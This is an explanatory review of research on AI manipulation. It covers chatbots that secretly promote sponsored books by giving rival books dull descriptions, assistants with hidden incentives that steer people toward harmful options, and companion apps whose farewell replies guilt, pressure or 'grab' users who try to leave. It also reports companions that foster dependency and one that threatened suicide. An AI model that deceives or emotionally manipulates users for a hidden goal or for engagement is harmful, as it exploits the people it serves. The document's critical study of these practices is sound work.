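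The scoring is most misleading for the labeled version, because someone who read every label might not think of open advertising as "bias". That person would answer no, score zero and never be asked to name a book. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may have distinguished advertising from bias. They also write that nearly two in three people failed to identify the promoted books despite the warning and the labels, but the 35.1% figure doesn't measure how many people saw or understood the labels.

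An earlier experiment found much more suspicion. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, had a GPT-4 shopping assistant steer people toward one of two products in an imaginary purchase. About 61% of participants noticed the steering. With only two products, it is presumably easier to see which one the assistant is promoting, and the researchers asked participants directly whether it had tried to influence their choice.

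About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had steered them the other way. The effect was weaker, but still present, among people who noticed the steering. Perhaps they thought the assistant's arguments were good even though they knew it was steering them.

### A book or a dollar

People steered by a bot may still be happy with what they got. To test this, Salvi and colleagues let each participant keep the book or take $1 instead. Books in the catalog cost $7.40 on average, yet only 30% to 39% of each group kept theirs. In a pilot that offered $2, nearly everyone took the money.

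About 38% of people in the three persuasion groups kept the book, compared with 33% in the search group and 30% in the group that chatted without persuasion. These differences could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues argue that the models must have produced real conviction, because people a bot had merely worn down would have taken the dollar. People in all five groups were about equally confident that the book suited them.

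But the test compares the chosen book with a dollar, not with the book the person would have picked without the push. About two-thirds of participants preferred the dollar, so most had little at stake. Since every book in the catalog had good reviews, a random nudge toward another book probably did readers little harm. The result is clearer on the seller's side. Persuasion changed which book people chose, but there is no firm evidence that it made them want a book more.

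The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion group, by 3.2 points in the chat without persuasion and by 1.2 points in the search group, where the drop could be chance. Because most people had already taken the dollar, a 5-point drop was a larger share of those who had kept their book. In the ordinary persuasion group, 26 of those roughly 150 people, or about one in six, now gave it up.

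The drop was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels. Salvi and colleagues suspect that these people learned much more from the full explanation than from the labels. Some people may also have distanced themselves from their choice because a researcher had just linked it to manipulation. Most of those who had kept a book still wanted it after learning how the assistant had sold it to them.

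### Selling one book by neglecting four

The researchers sorted the models' persuasion techniques into eleven types: six that promote a book and five that disparage one. Three language models coded every description for these techniques, and a technique counted only if all three found it. Their combined judgments closely matched those of two human coders on a sample.

The promotional techniques were emotional or superlative language, appeals to popularity, claims that the book suited the particular reader, unverifiable praise, false praise, and treating sponsorship as a sign of quality. A model could make a book seem less appealing by adding caveats, describing it flatly, comparing it unfavorably with another, or making unverifiable or false criticisms.

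The ordinary persuader used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for other books. The gap was 65 points for claims of a personal fit, 43 for praise that nobody could check, and only 3 for outright false praise. It gave caveats for the other books 55 points more often and flat descriptions 42 points more often. Its descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average.

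Caveats and flat descriptions of the competing books predicted a sponsored choice better than any form of praise did. This is a correlation, because the models chose their techniques during the conversations, and a hesitant customer might both prompt more caveats and be easier to sway. But the subtle assistant's results fit the pattern. It almost stopped describing the other books flatly, halved its extra claims of a personal fit, and sold far fewer sponsored books.

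A rule against lying would prohibit almost none of this steering, and neither would the list of banned tactics in Tannenbaum's field trial, which covered tactics such as false urgency and invented reviews. An assistant can give four books a dull, accurate sentence each and the fifth an enthusiastic paragraph. The bias is visible only when someone compares all five descriptions, which software may do better than a shopper.

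Language models can also write good advertisements, though an ordinary ad can't control how rival products are presented, as a shopping chatbot can. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) first compared one-line phone ads written by GPT-3.5 with ads written by people, and the preferences of 400 participants split almost evenly. In a second study, 800 people chose between complete ads with pictures, and 59.1% preferred the AI-made one. The AI's lead was largest when the ads appealed to expert authority or popularity. It disappeared when the ads urged people to buy before time ran out, perhaps because shoppers recognize that trick whoever writes it.

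The second study used one pair of ads for each type of appeal, so a better human ad could have changed the result. Nobody bought anything, and the pictures may have mattered as much as the words. Meguellati and colleagues report that the AI ads still won among people who correctly identified them, but 235 of those people chose the AI ad and 232 chose the human one, which is almost a tie. Participants guessed which ad was AI-made after stating their preference, so liking an ad may have influenced the guess.

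### A hidden goal is enough

Salvi and colleagues told their models to think carefully about persuasive strategies. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether such coaching matters. They gave 233 people imaginary decisions about money or personal problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. One group consulted a neutral assistant, a second consulted an assistant with a hidden incentive to promote a harmful option, and a third consulted one with the same incentive and a list of established psychological tactics.

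In the decisions about money, people moved to a harmful option in about 61% of cases with the hidden incentive alone and 60% with the tactics added. With the neutral assistant, the rate was 28% in the detailed results and 36% in the summary, much lower in either case. In the personal decisions, the rates were about 42% for both manipulative assistants and 13% for the neutral one.

The tactics may even have made the hidden motive easier to notice. Among people who asked about money, none of those with the neutral assistant mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13% of those whose assistant had only the hidden incentive and 29% of those whose assistant also had the tactics. Each group had only about 40 people, so the difference between the last two figures is uncertain. Most people in all three groups still found the assistant helpful.

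*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a much larger set of experiments. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. They told one version of the model to use particular manipulative techniques and gave another only a hidden goal, with instructions not to deceive anyone. They found that the model could change both beliefs and behavior, including decisions about real money.

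The researchers also found that the number of manipulative techniques in a conversation did not reliably predict whether it changed anyone's mind. An auditor who counts guilt trips and false deadlines may therefore miss the most effective conversations. The results also varied by country and subject, so an experiment on American book buyers may not apply to Indian investors, for example.

### Which disclosures help

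If people can't see that an assistant is working for someone else, the obvious remedy is to tell them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested two ways of doing so on 1,500 British adults, though in chats about politics rather than shopping. Participants rated their support for one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, chatted with a bot that argued for it, and then rated it again. The bot had instructions to persuade them with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal.

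Among participants who received no disclosure, support rose by 12.6 points. It rose by 13.1 points among those who were told on a card that they were about to talk to an AI and reminded by a banner throughout the chat. A third group saw the same card with an extra notice that the bot "is instructed to change your opinion". The notice also included the position the bot would argue for, its method and the text of its instructions, including the order to hide its purpose. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points.

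The AI label probably failed because it gave people no new information. In every group, 98% to 99% knew that they had been talking to an AI, and nearly 30% of those who had seen no label falsely remembered one. In the loan calls described earlier, by contrast, customers could easily have mistaken the bot's voice for a person's, which helps explain why purchases fell by 79.7% when it disclosed at the start that it was a bot.

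Salvi and colleagues' result fits this pattern less well, because their warning did reveal that the chatbot would promote some products. The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 4. Persuasion had raised that share by 41 points, so even a 15-point fall would remove just over a third of the effect, whereas the British notice removed half. The comparison is also a little less secure because the group that saw the warning took part two weeks after the group that didn't, in a separate study.

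One likely reason for the difference is that the British participants could read the bot's instructions, while the shoppers were told which books were sponsored but not that the assistant would talk down the others. The assistant was also harder to resist. Someone who distrusts a political argument can keep her earlier opinion, but the shoppers had to choose a book, and labeling one as sponsored didn't improve the dull descriptions of the other four.

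The two outcomes also differ in how easily people can adjust them. A person who has just read that a bot is meant to change her opinion may not want to admit that it did. An experiment that showed shoppers the assistant's full instructions would help separate these explanations.

Labels can also fail because people don't notice them. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) describes an experiment with ads inside a chatbot's replies and a disclosure modeled on Google's sponsored search results. Of the 60 people who got the disclosure, 27 noticed it, 4 clicked on it and 29 did neither. Some participants asked the chatbot to leave the ads out, and one complained that the chatbot had mentioned the same brand three times.

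Companies have little reason to volunteer the kind of notice that worked in Britain, because it halved the bot's influence and led people to judge the campaign's methods less acceptable and support stronger penalties against it. The notice also depends on the company describing its instructions to the bot honestly, and people may start to ignore it after seeing it many times. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the goal, the method and the order to conceal together, so it is unclear which of them produced the effects.

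Less persuasion also doesn't always mean better judgment. The bot in this experiment was instructed to use evidence, and some of its arguments may have been good reasons for people to change their minds. Participants who saw the notice looked for flaws and argued back more, which is encouraging, but the experiment didn't measure whether they rejected weak arguments more often than strong ones.

### Small stakes and direct orders

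The results of these experiments probably apply better to low-stakes choices, such as picking a novel, than to high-stakes ones, such as picking a mortgage. Participants in Salvi and colleagues' experiment expected a free book, and the researchers asked them not to look up the titles online. A person spending $1,000 on a laptop can read reviews, ask a second assistant or take more time to decide. The purchases in Werner and colleagues' experiment and the decisions in Sabour and colleagues' were hypothetical, so a bad choice had no consequences.

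Steering could also be stronger in real use. Salvi and colleagues promoted books at random, while an advertiser would target customers already inclined to buy. A single eleven-minute session can't show whether people would trust an assistant more after a year of use or would have noticed the steering by then.

The instructions are a bigger limitation. The shopping models were instructed to push sponsored books, and the prompt for the unlabeled versions added that participants had consented to deception. That was true in the study, but a shop couldn't honestly write it. The labeled assistant succeeded more than half the time without that line, so it wasn't essential for hard selling. It may have mattered more for the concealment.

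Models don't always follow such instructions, either. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr were preparing their experiment, their OpenAI model refused in five of ten trials to argue for a flat tax that would raise taxes on people with lower incomes. It complied every time after they softened the wording. A company that wanted a persuasive bot could presumably try different wordings too.

The experiments show that a seller can make a chatbot steer shoppers by instructing it to. They can't show how many shops do this, or whether a model would learn to neglect competing products if a company simply trained it on sales. Werner and colleagues point out that a model could also favor some products without anyone intending it, if its training data covers them much more than others.

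## Audits of companion apps and experiments on their farewell messages

The shopping experiments showed how chatbots behave when researchers instruct them to sell. Learning how products already on the market behave requires an audit, a systematic test done without access to a product's internals. De Freitas and colleagues audited six companion apps by saying goodbye to them 1,200 times, then tested some of the apps' replies on volunteers.

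### Who says goodbye to a chatbot

Some users say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas calls this a "voluntary signal" that the user is about to leave. Because the user is still there to read a reply, the app has one more chance to keep the conversation going.

To find out how common goodbyes are, the researchers searched three collections of chats for 60 expressions such as "goodbye", "gtg" and "ttyl". They found at least one in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot that has been online since 2008, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a newer companion app for well-being. The third collection came from an experiment in which people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, and 11.8% of its 2,198 conversations contained at least one of the expressions.

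Farewells were more common in longer conversations and appeared in more than half of some of the longest. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that engaged users are especially likely to announce that they are leaving. They may be right, but they searched each conversation from beginning to end, so longer ones had more chances to contain a match. None of the chats came from Replika, Character.ai or the other big companion apps, whose users may have different habits.

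### 1,200 goodbyes

The audit covered PolyBuzz, Talkie, Character.ai, Chai, Replika and Flourish. The researchers expected Flourish to behave differently because it focuses on mental health and is a public benefit corporation, a company committed to a social purpose as well as profit.

The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user in every conversation, with instructions to sound casual and ask follow-up questions. After four exchanges, they sent a farewell picked at random from a list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and saved the app's reply. They collected 200 replies from each app, using a new account or a fresh chat each time so that earlier conversations wouldn't affect the result. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, which offer many characters, they chose at random from the popular ones on the screen.

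Two of the authors then read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six types.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21.1% |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | The character offers to show a selfie | 15.5% |
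| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm | 13.4% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The character carries on talking | 3.2% |

The shares add up to 107%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.

PolyBuzz used at least one of these tactics in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish used none of them. With 200 replies per app, the margin of error for the other five apps is 5 to 7 points. The difference between PolyBuzz and Talkie could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between those two and Chai is too large for that.

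The average for the five apps other than Flourish is 37.4%, and including Flourish would lower it to 31.2%. An earlier version of the paper gave 43% in its abstract, which didn't match its results. The later version corrects the abstract to 37%, but its closing discussion still says "nearly half". HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), an announcement of a talk by De Freitas, says "over one-third". The larger figure had already spread by then. Tangermann wrote in *Harvard Research Finds That AI Is Emotionally Manipulating You* that almost half of the most popular apps use these tactics, but elsewhere in the article gave the correct count of five out of six.

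The two readers agreed almost perfectly, which shows that they applied the categories consistently, but it doesn't show that every reply in those categories is manipulative. A friend might ask "Are you going somewhere?" out of interest. The short conversations may also have raised the rates, because "You're leaving already?" is a natural reply to someone who has been asking friendly questions and logs off after four exchanges. De Freitas and colleagues instead conclude from the short chats that the apps try by default to keep users from leaving, even before a relationship has developed. An audit with longer chats could show which interpretation is better.

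### What the replies do to people

In May 2025, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. They then had to choose one of three farewells to send. Jessie answered some people with a friendly goodbye and others with a line from the audit. The researchers tested five of the six tactics, leaving out replies that ignore the goodbye. A prominent button for ending the conversation then appeared, and people could press it or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

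| Jessie's reply | Messages sent afterward | Seconds spent afterward | Words written afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 2.5 |
| "One more thing" (fear of missing out) | 3.60 | 98 | 17.4 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 16.1 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 13.8 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 10.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 9.9 |

All five tactics clearly beat the friendly goodbye on all three measures, and the "one more thing" hook was the strongest.

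The paper's best-known claim is that manipulative farewells raise engagement by "up to 14×". The number comes from the messages people sent after the hook, and it counts the increase over the friendly goodbye:

(3.60 − 0.23) ÷ 0.23 ≈ 14.7

The hook's average is therefore almost 16 times the baseline. Both multiples are so large mainly because the baseline is small. At most 23 in 100 people wrote anything after a friendly goodbye. The hook added 82 seconds and a little over three messages, averaging about five words each. That is a modest gain from one goodbye, although an app with millions of users could get it many times a day.

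The friendly goodbye also closed the conversation, while "one more thing" almost required an answer. An ordinary question, such as what the user was doing that evening, might have kept people typing too, but no group was asked one. The experiment shows that these lines prolong a conversation, but not how much of the effect comes from emotional pressure and how much from giving people something to reply to.

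The researchers read 250 conversations, 50 for each tactic, in which people had sent at least one more message after the bot's manipulative line. In about 75% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. About 43% of people were polite, 31% were curious and 15% objected to the bot's behavior, with some overlap. Everyone who replied to the hook showed curiosity. Restraint drew the most objections, from about a third of people, but one person whose arm the bot had "grabbed" still offered to come back after 8 p.m. So for most of the tactics, much of the added engagement was people trying to leave without being rude.

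### Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment

After the chat, people rated how they had felt when the bot answered their goodbye. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hook. For every tactic, angrier people sent more messages and wrote more words but didn't stay longer, which fits short, irritated replies. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the increase.

The lack of enjoyment undercuts the defense that people stay because they like the product. But the researchers asked whether continuing had seemed fun at the moment of the goodbye, not whether people were glad afterward that they had stayed. The role of these feelings is also less certain than the effect itself, since the researchers didn't randomize them. In a second experiment with the same hook, curiosity accounted for only about 0.3 extra messages and 6 or 7 extra seconds, so curiosity as the questionnaire measured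 it probably explains a small part of the effect.

That second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested whether the hook works better after a longer conversation. Half of them chatted for 5 minutes before the farewell and half for 15, and the extra time made no detectable difference. The hook worked on people who had only just met the chatbot, so it doesn't need an emotional bond. But a 15-minute chat can't show how people would respond after a year of nightly conversations, and De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that guilt might work much better on people with a long attachment.

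### The hook that costs nothing

After the first experiment, a participant posted a screenshot of Jessie's farewell on Reddit, where others called the bot "clingy" and "whiny". To measure how such reactions might hurt a company, the researchers then showed 1,137 people a short exchange from an imaginary companion app and asked how likely they would be to stop using it, on a scale from 0 to 100.

People's average inclination to quit was 46 after a neutral reply. It rose to 74 when the bot grabbed the user, 70 when it pleaded and 60 when it demanded an answer. The remark about leaving too soon scored 48 and the hook 43, neither measurably different from the neutral reply. One of these two lines had also kept people typing longest.

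The comparison may make the hook look slightly better than it is. For this experiment, the researchers replaced the friendly goodbye with a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which might put some people off too. Participants were also judging an app they had never used, so they had no character to lose and no subscription to cancel.

In an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas said that people are not very good at detecting manipulation by this kind of hook. The experiment suggests something slightly different, because people did rate the hook as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but this didn't make them want to leave. Noticing manipulation may still offer some protection, since the HBS AI Institute reports that people who perceive a manipulative intent are less drawn in by curiosity.

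### Five apps from sign-up to cancellation

Much of the selling in companion apps happens on the screens around the conversation. Rauh and colleagues examined those screens in five apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. From a list of more than 130 companion apps, they chose the five with the most users among those that focus on relationships and let people customize a character.

In November 2025, a researcher followed a script through each app on a factory-reset phone and recorded the screen. In the first stage, the researcher signed up and created a character. In the second, they explored everything available without paying. In the third, they bought virtual currency and a subscription, tried the paid features, and went through the steps to cancel. They also stayed away from the app for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications it sent.

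The whole team annotated the sign-up stage to learn the method. Two researchers then independently annotated the other two stages for each app and met to match up their notes. Two people did this so that less would be missed, and they didn't aim for full agreement.

| Category | Instances | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear, missing, late or false information | 87 | Claims that a character has "infinite" memory |
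| Lopsided or restricted choices | 100 | A paid chat model set as the default when free ones exist |
| Other dark patterns | 89 | A full-screen video ad every time the user opens a chat |
| Human-like presentation | 171 | A diary of what the character did while the user was away |
| Stereotypes and erotica | 55 | Sexualized characters on the opening screen |
| Performance problems | 65 | Generated images that look worse than the app's own samples |

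In 28 of the 87 problems with information, the information was missing. It was unclear in 26, misleading in 18, given too late in 8 and outright false in only 7. Outright falsehoods were also rare in the book-buying experiment. Replika accounted for 26 of the 87 problems, and the other apps for 14 to 18 each.

Many of the patterns use the user's relationship with the character to sell things. Paradot tells users that their character is forming memories, and when they click to see them, the app first offers an upgrade. Replika shows the character in the background of its subscription screen, and the character reacts happily when the user buys something for it. Linky, Paradot and Replika assign the relationship a level, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy" with the character.

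These totals don't rank the apps by harm, because an ad that interrupts every chat counts once, the same as a vague sentence in a settings menu. The recordings also cover only a new user's first days with each app. The researchers had registered as a man interested in women, which may have affected how much sexual content they saw.

To see whether ordinary users noticed the same things, Rauh and colleagues gathered 13,984 Google Play reviews from April 2025 to April 2026. For each type of behavior, they wrote an example review describing it, used software to find the 20 most similar real reviews, and counted how many of those described the behavior. For dark patterns and performance problems, they searched only the 4,432 reviews with three stars or fewer. One Linky user complained that "you can't cancel subscriptions", and a Nomi user said the paid features didn't work after the payment had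 gone through. The differences between apps were broadly similar to those in the recordings. The method confirms that such complaints exist but can't show how common they are, because the researchers searched specifically for them.

The researchers also told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's answered, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Linky's and Replika's asked for a reason. HiWaifu's tried mild guilt and then walked away, and Paradot sent only a picture of the character with a blank expression. One message per app is far too small a sample to estimate a rate, but these replies resemble the ones De Freitas and colleagues collected. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026), some users in relationships with AI companions describe much more desperate pleas.

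### Why would a bot cling?

De Freitas and colleagues do not settle whether companies made their bots try to keep users from leaving in order to earn more. They come close to saying that companies did when they write that some platforms "actively exploit" farewells, but they list as open questions whether the replies come from training, developers' instructions or side effects of fine-tuning, and whether the designers know how common the replies are.

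Training for engagement could produce such replies, but the audit's results don't fit this explanation very well. Of the five apps that used these tactics, Chai had the lowest rate, even though it trained its models for engagement. The researchers reached Chai through an interface for programmers, so they may have tested a different setup from the one users see. Training for engagement could also show up in other parts of a conversation.

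The mix of tactics is a further reason to doubt that the companies tuned their farewells by testing them on users. Testing should have led them to use many hooks, which worked best and didn't measurably increase people's intention to quit, and to drop pleas, which worked worst and put people off. Yet the five apps used hooks in only about 6% of their replies and pleas in about 8%. This evidence is only suggestive, because people who love their companion may respond to "I need you" more than volunteers did after 15 minutes with Jessie.

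Clinging could also come from the character's description, which tells the model whom to play. On platforms such as Character.ai, users write many of these descriptions. A model told to play a jealous vampire will probably object when the user leaves. The asterisks around "grabs you by the arm" are a common way to mark actions in online role play. Linky has a category for possessive, obsessive lovers, presumably because some users enjoy them. PolyBuzz and Talkie, which had the highest rates, offer many characters, but so does Character.ai, whose rate was less than half as high.

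Even without such a description, a model told to be an affectionate companion may just be imitating love stories, in which people rarely part by saying "Goodbye and take care".

Commercial incentives can shape even the characters that users make. Rauh and colleagues found that Linky, HiWaifu and Paradot show how popular each character is and reward the creators of popular ones with virtual currency. If clingy characters hold people's attention, they will rise in the rankings and users will write more of them. The company would then profit from manipulative farewells that it had neither written nor trained a model to produce. The farewell audit picked popular characters on three of its platforms, so its results could reflect this selection.

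Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same character descriptions to a model not trained for companionship. If it discouraged users from leaving just as often, engagement training wouldn't be necessary to explain the replies. They could also compare how a cheerful librarian character and a jealous boyfriend character respond to goodbyes. If both discouraged users from leaving equally often, the description would be an unlikely cause. Only the company's instructions, training scores and internal messages can show what it wanted.

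An app's interface is better evidence of its developer's intent than the text its model generates. A model can produce "I would miss you" without anyone scripting it, but someone had to design Replika's subscription screen with the character in the background, and someone at Paradot had to decide how many relationship points an action earns. Of the 171 instances of human-like presentation that Rauh and colleagues recorded, 67 were in the interface, 84 were in text or images from a model, and 20 could have been either.

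### What Flourish settles

Flourish produced no manipulative farewells in 200 attempts, so its true rate is almost certainly below 2%. De Freitas and colleagues are therefore right that manipulative farewells are not inevitable in companion apps.

They also read the contrast as support for the idea that focusing on wellness rather than retention changes how an app behaves. That is plausible, but one comparison can't show it, because Flourish differs from the other apps in several ways that could each explain its plain goodbyes. At the time of the audit, it carried no ads and sold no premium extras. It also offered a single supportive companion instead of a range of characters such as lovers and villains, and it may have used a different model with different instructions.

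Replika is a closer comparison because it also offers one supportive companion, and its maker describes it as a complement to real relationships. Yet 31% of its replies pressed users to stay, so user-written characters can't be the whole explanation. But Replika also sells romance, so the commercial motive and the romantic storylines both remain possible explanations. A better test would compare several wellness apps that charge for premium features with several that don't, or follow one app before and after it starts selling subscriptions.

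Uncertainty about the motive doesn't excuse the companies, since a user kept up late by a teaser loses the same sleep whatever produced it. Companies could also test their own apps with a few hundred goodbyes, as the researchers did. Since the study became public in 2025, a company that keeps such replies has at least chosen to tolerate them. Repeating the audit would show which companies have kept them, although the products would not be quite the same, since Replika launched a full rebuild of its platform in 2026.

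## What users report and what trials of long-term use find

The audits tested accounts that were minutes or days old, and the farewell experiments lasted less than half an hour. Some people talk to the same companion for a year or more. Interviews and diaries record how these people experience a bot's behavior, but can't show how they would have fared without the bot. Randomized trials can estimate a bot's average effect on participants, though only over the weeks the trial lasts.

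### Sixteen relationships

Yixin Chen and Alexis Hiniker interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Ten of the relationships were ongoing. Six participants were involved with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps. Thirteen shared parts of their chat histories with the researchers.

Chen and Hiniker sort the bots' behavior into three groups. In one, which they call manufactured intimacy, the bot speeds up the relationship, claims a deep understanding of the user or insists that it is real. One woman's relationship began when a chatbot ended an essay by thanking "my human partner". She asked what it had just written, and it asked whether she would be willing.

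Bots foster co-dependency by making users feel needed. When a student wrote that he was tired of studying, his companion replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. He immediately asked what was worrying it.

The remaining group covers crossed boundaries, such as possessiveness, unwanted sexual talk and picking fights. When one woman tried to leave a jealous companion, it threatened to kill itself. Another user had based the companion's character on a mentally ill man in a book, which may explain the threat. The threat was also bad for business, since the woman said she was now scared to try another AI relationship.

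Chen and Hiniker call such tactics "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users serve the product's interests rather than their own. The clearest link to money comes from a woman whose companion blocked her whenever they argued. She used up her free daily messages winning him back and then had to pay for more. The message limit made the quarrels profitable, though her account doesn't show that the company planned them.

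The researchers conclude that companions "are designed to hold onto their users", but interviews can't establish that. They recruited participants through online forums and by contacting people who had posted about their relationships. Participants chose which chats to share, and the researchers sometimes asked for tense conversations. The study shows that this behavior occurs in many products, but not how often.

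*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports that the same 16 people also described benefits. Participants said their companions had improved their well-being, eased symptoms of mental illness and taught them social skills. Some felt more confident about waiting for a human partner who would treat them well. But participants also compared the relationship to a drug they couldn't quit, and said it left them less interested in dating people. Four made statements suggesting that their companion might one day leave the digital world, perhaps to meet them in the afterlife.

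The same user can report both a benefit and trouble quitting. An autistic man said that his AI companion, which claimed to be autistic too, helped his mental health enough to be worth the $40 he paid. He had also tried to leave the app Kindroid but went back because its characters seemed so alive.

### When users call it addiction

In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 334 Reddit posts and comments from 14 forums, written between ChatGPT's release and April 2025. They found three patterns. Some people lost themselves in role-played stories, some relied on a bot as a friend or partner, and others kept going down "epistemic rabbit holes", asking one question after another. All three groups were attracted to a "genie" that gave them exactly what they wanted with almost no effort. Many users described symptoms that researchers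 associate with other addictions, such as relapse and conflict with the rest of their lives.

The researchers found these entries by searching for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", so the sample is largely people who already saw their use that way. It can't show how common the problem is, and nobody examined the writers. Some critics reject the label because they see too little evidence that chatbots impair people's lives. Shen and colleagues acknowledge the risk of calling ordinary habits an illness, but argue that missing real problems also does harm.

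They also quote the message that Character.AI showed in 2025 to people deleting their accounts. It warned users that they would lose their characters, their chats and "the love that we shared". This message was part of the app's interface rather than a plea from a character.

### The case that companions help

The best evidence of benefit comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), by the same research group that audited the apps' farewells. The researchers randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes with a chatbot, with another person, on YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by about 7 points after a chat with the bot or a person. It didn't change measurably after YouTube and rose by 5 points among people who did nothing. The researchers excluded about half of their recruits, mostly for misunderstanding a confusing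 question, but the results held when they put those people back in.

A longer experiment compared people who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week with people who only reported how lonely they felt. Among the 314 who completed all seven chats, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it. That is an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another.)

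In another experiment, with 1,381 people, a caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, while an unemotional assistant running on the same model reduced it by 2.1. People felt much more "heard" by the companion, which statistically explained most of the difference. An engaging personality can therefore be part of what helps users, even though companies can also exploit it.

The week-long experiment doesn't show that the relief accumulated. The comparison group's loneliness averaged roughly 36 points, about the same as the chatbot group's level before each chat. Each conversation helped, but people seem to have come back the next day about as lonely as they would have been without the chatbot. A later abstract of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* describes "momentary reductions in loneliness after use".

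Momentary relief still has value, especially for someone with nobody to call late at night. When a person is available, though, a bot may help less. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a study in which texting a randomly assigned stranger every day reduced loneliness more than texting a companion bot every day. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

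### A month of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial that researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran with 981 people. Everyone used ChatGPT for at least a few minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a way of chatting (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or the person's own choice).

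The differences between the assigned groups were tiny. On a scale from 1 to 4, people who used either voice ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people who typed, and slightly less dependent on the chatbot. People assigned personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own, but slightly less dependent.

The trial's best-known finding is that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers didn't assign how long people used it, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have used it more. The group comparisons are also harder to interpret because the researchers adjusted them for time spent, which differed by assigned group. People chatted for about 6 minutes a day with the engaging voice and about 4 by text.

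Over the month, participants on average became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of the holidays or the season. Participants averaged only about 5 minutes of use a day, so the trial also provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours.

### Wanting more and liking it less

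Addiction researchers distinguish liking something from wanting it, because people can crave things they no longer enjoy much. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a friendly chatbot can separate the two in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They identified a direction in a language model's internal activity that corresponded to seeking a relationship, then added or subtracted it to create five settings, from cold and formal to very warm.

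They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the settings for a four-week trial, with a 5-to-10-minute conversation every weekday. They also randomized whether people discussed emotional or political topics and whether the bot remembered past chats. The table compares the warm settings with the cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
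| How engaging the bot was | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) | No clear change |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Gap grew slightly |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end |

People enjoyed the warm bots less as the weeks passed but became more attached to them. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, while the warmest setting put some people off. The typical model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than the moderate setting.

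Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each person's responses changed over time. About 23% grew sadder about conversations ending while liking the bot less, which the researchers call signals of dependency. Warm bots produced one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people who used them instead of cold ones. Warm bots combined with emotional topics produced one extra case for every 11 people, compared with cold bots and political topics.

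"Dependency" is a strong word for these trends. The trial measured wanting by how sad people felt when conversations ended, and much of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. The researchers also scheduled the conversations, so the trial couldn't show whether anyone would have neglected other things to have more of them. People could choose whether to say goodbye to the bot at the end, and those with warm bots weren't measurably more likely to do so.

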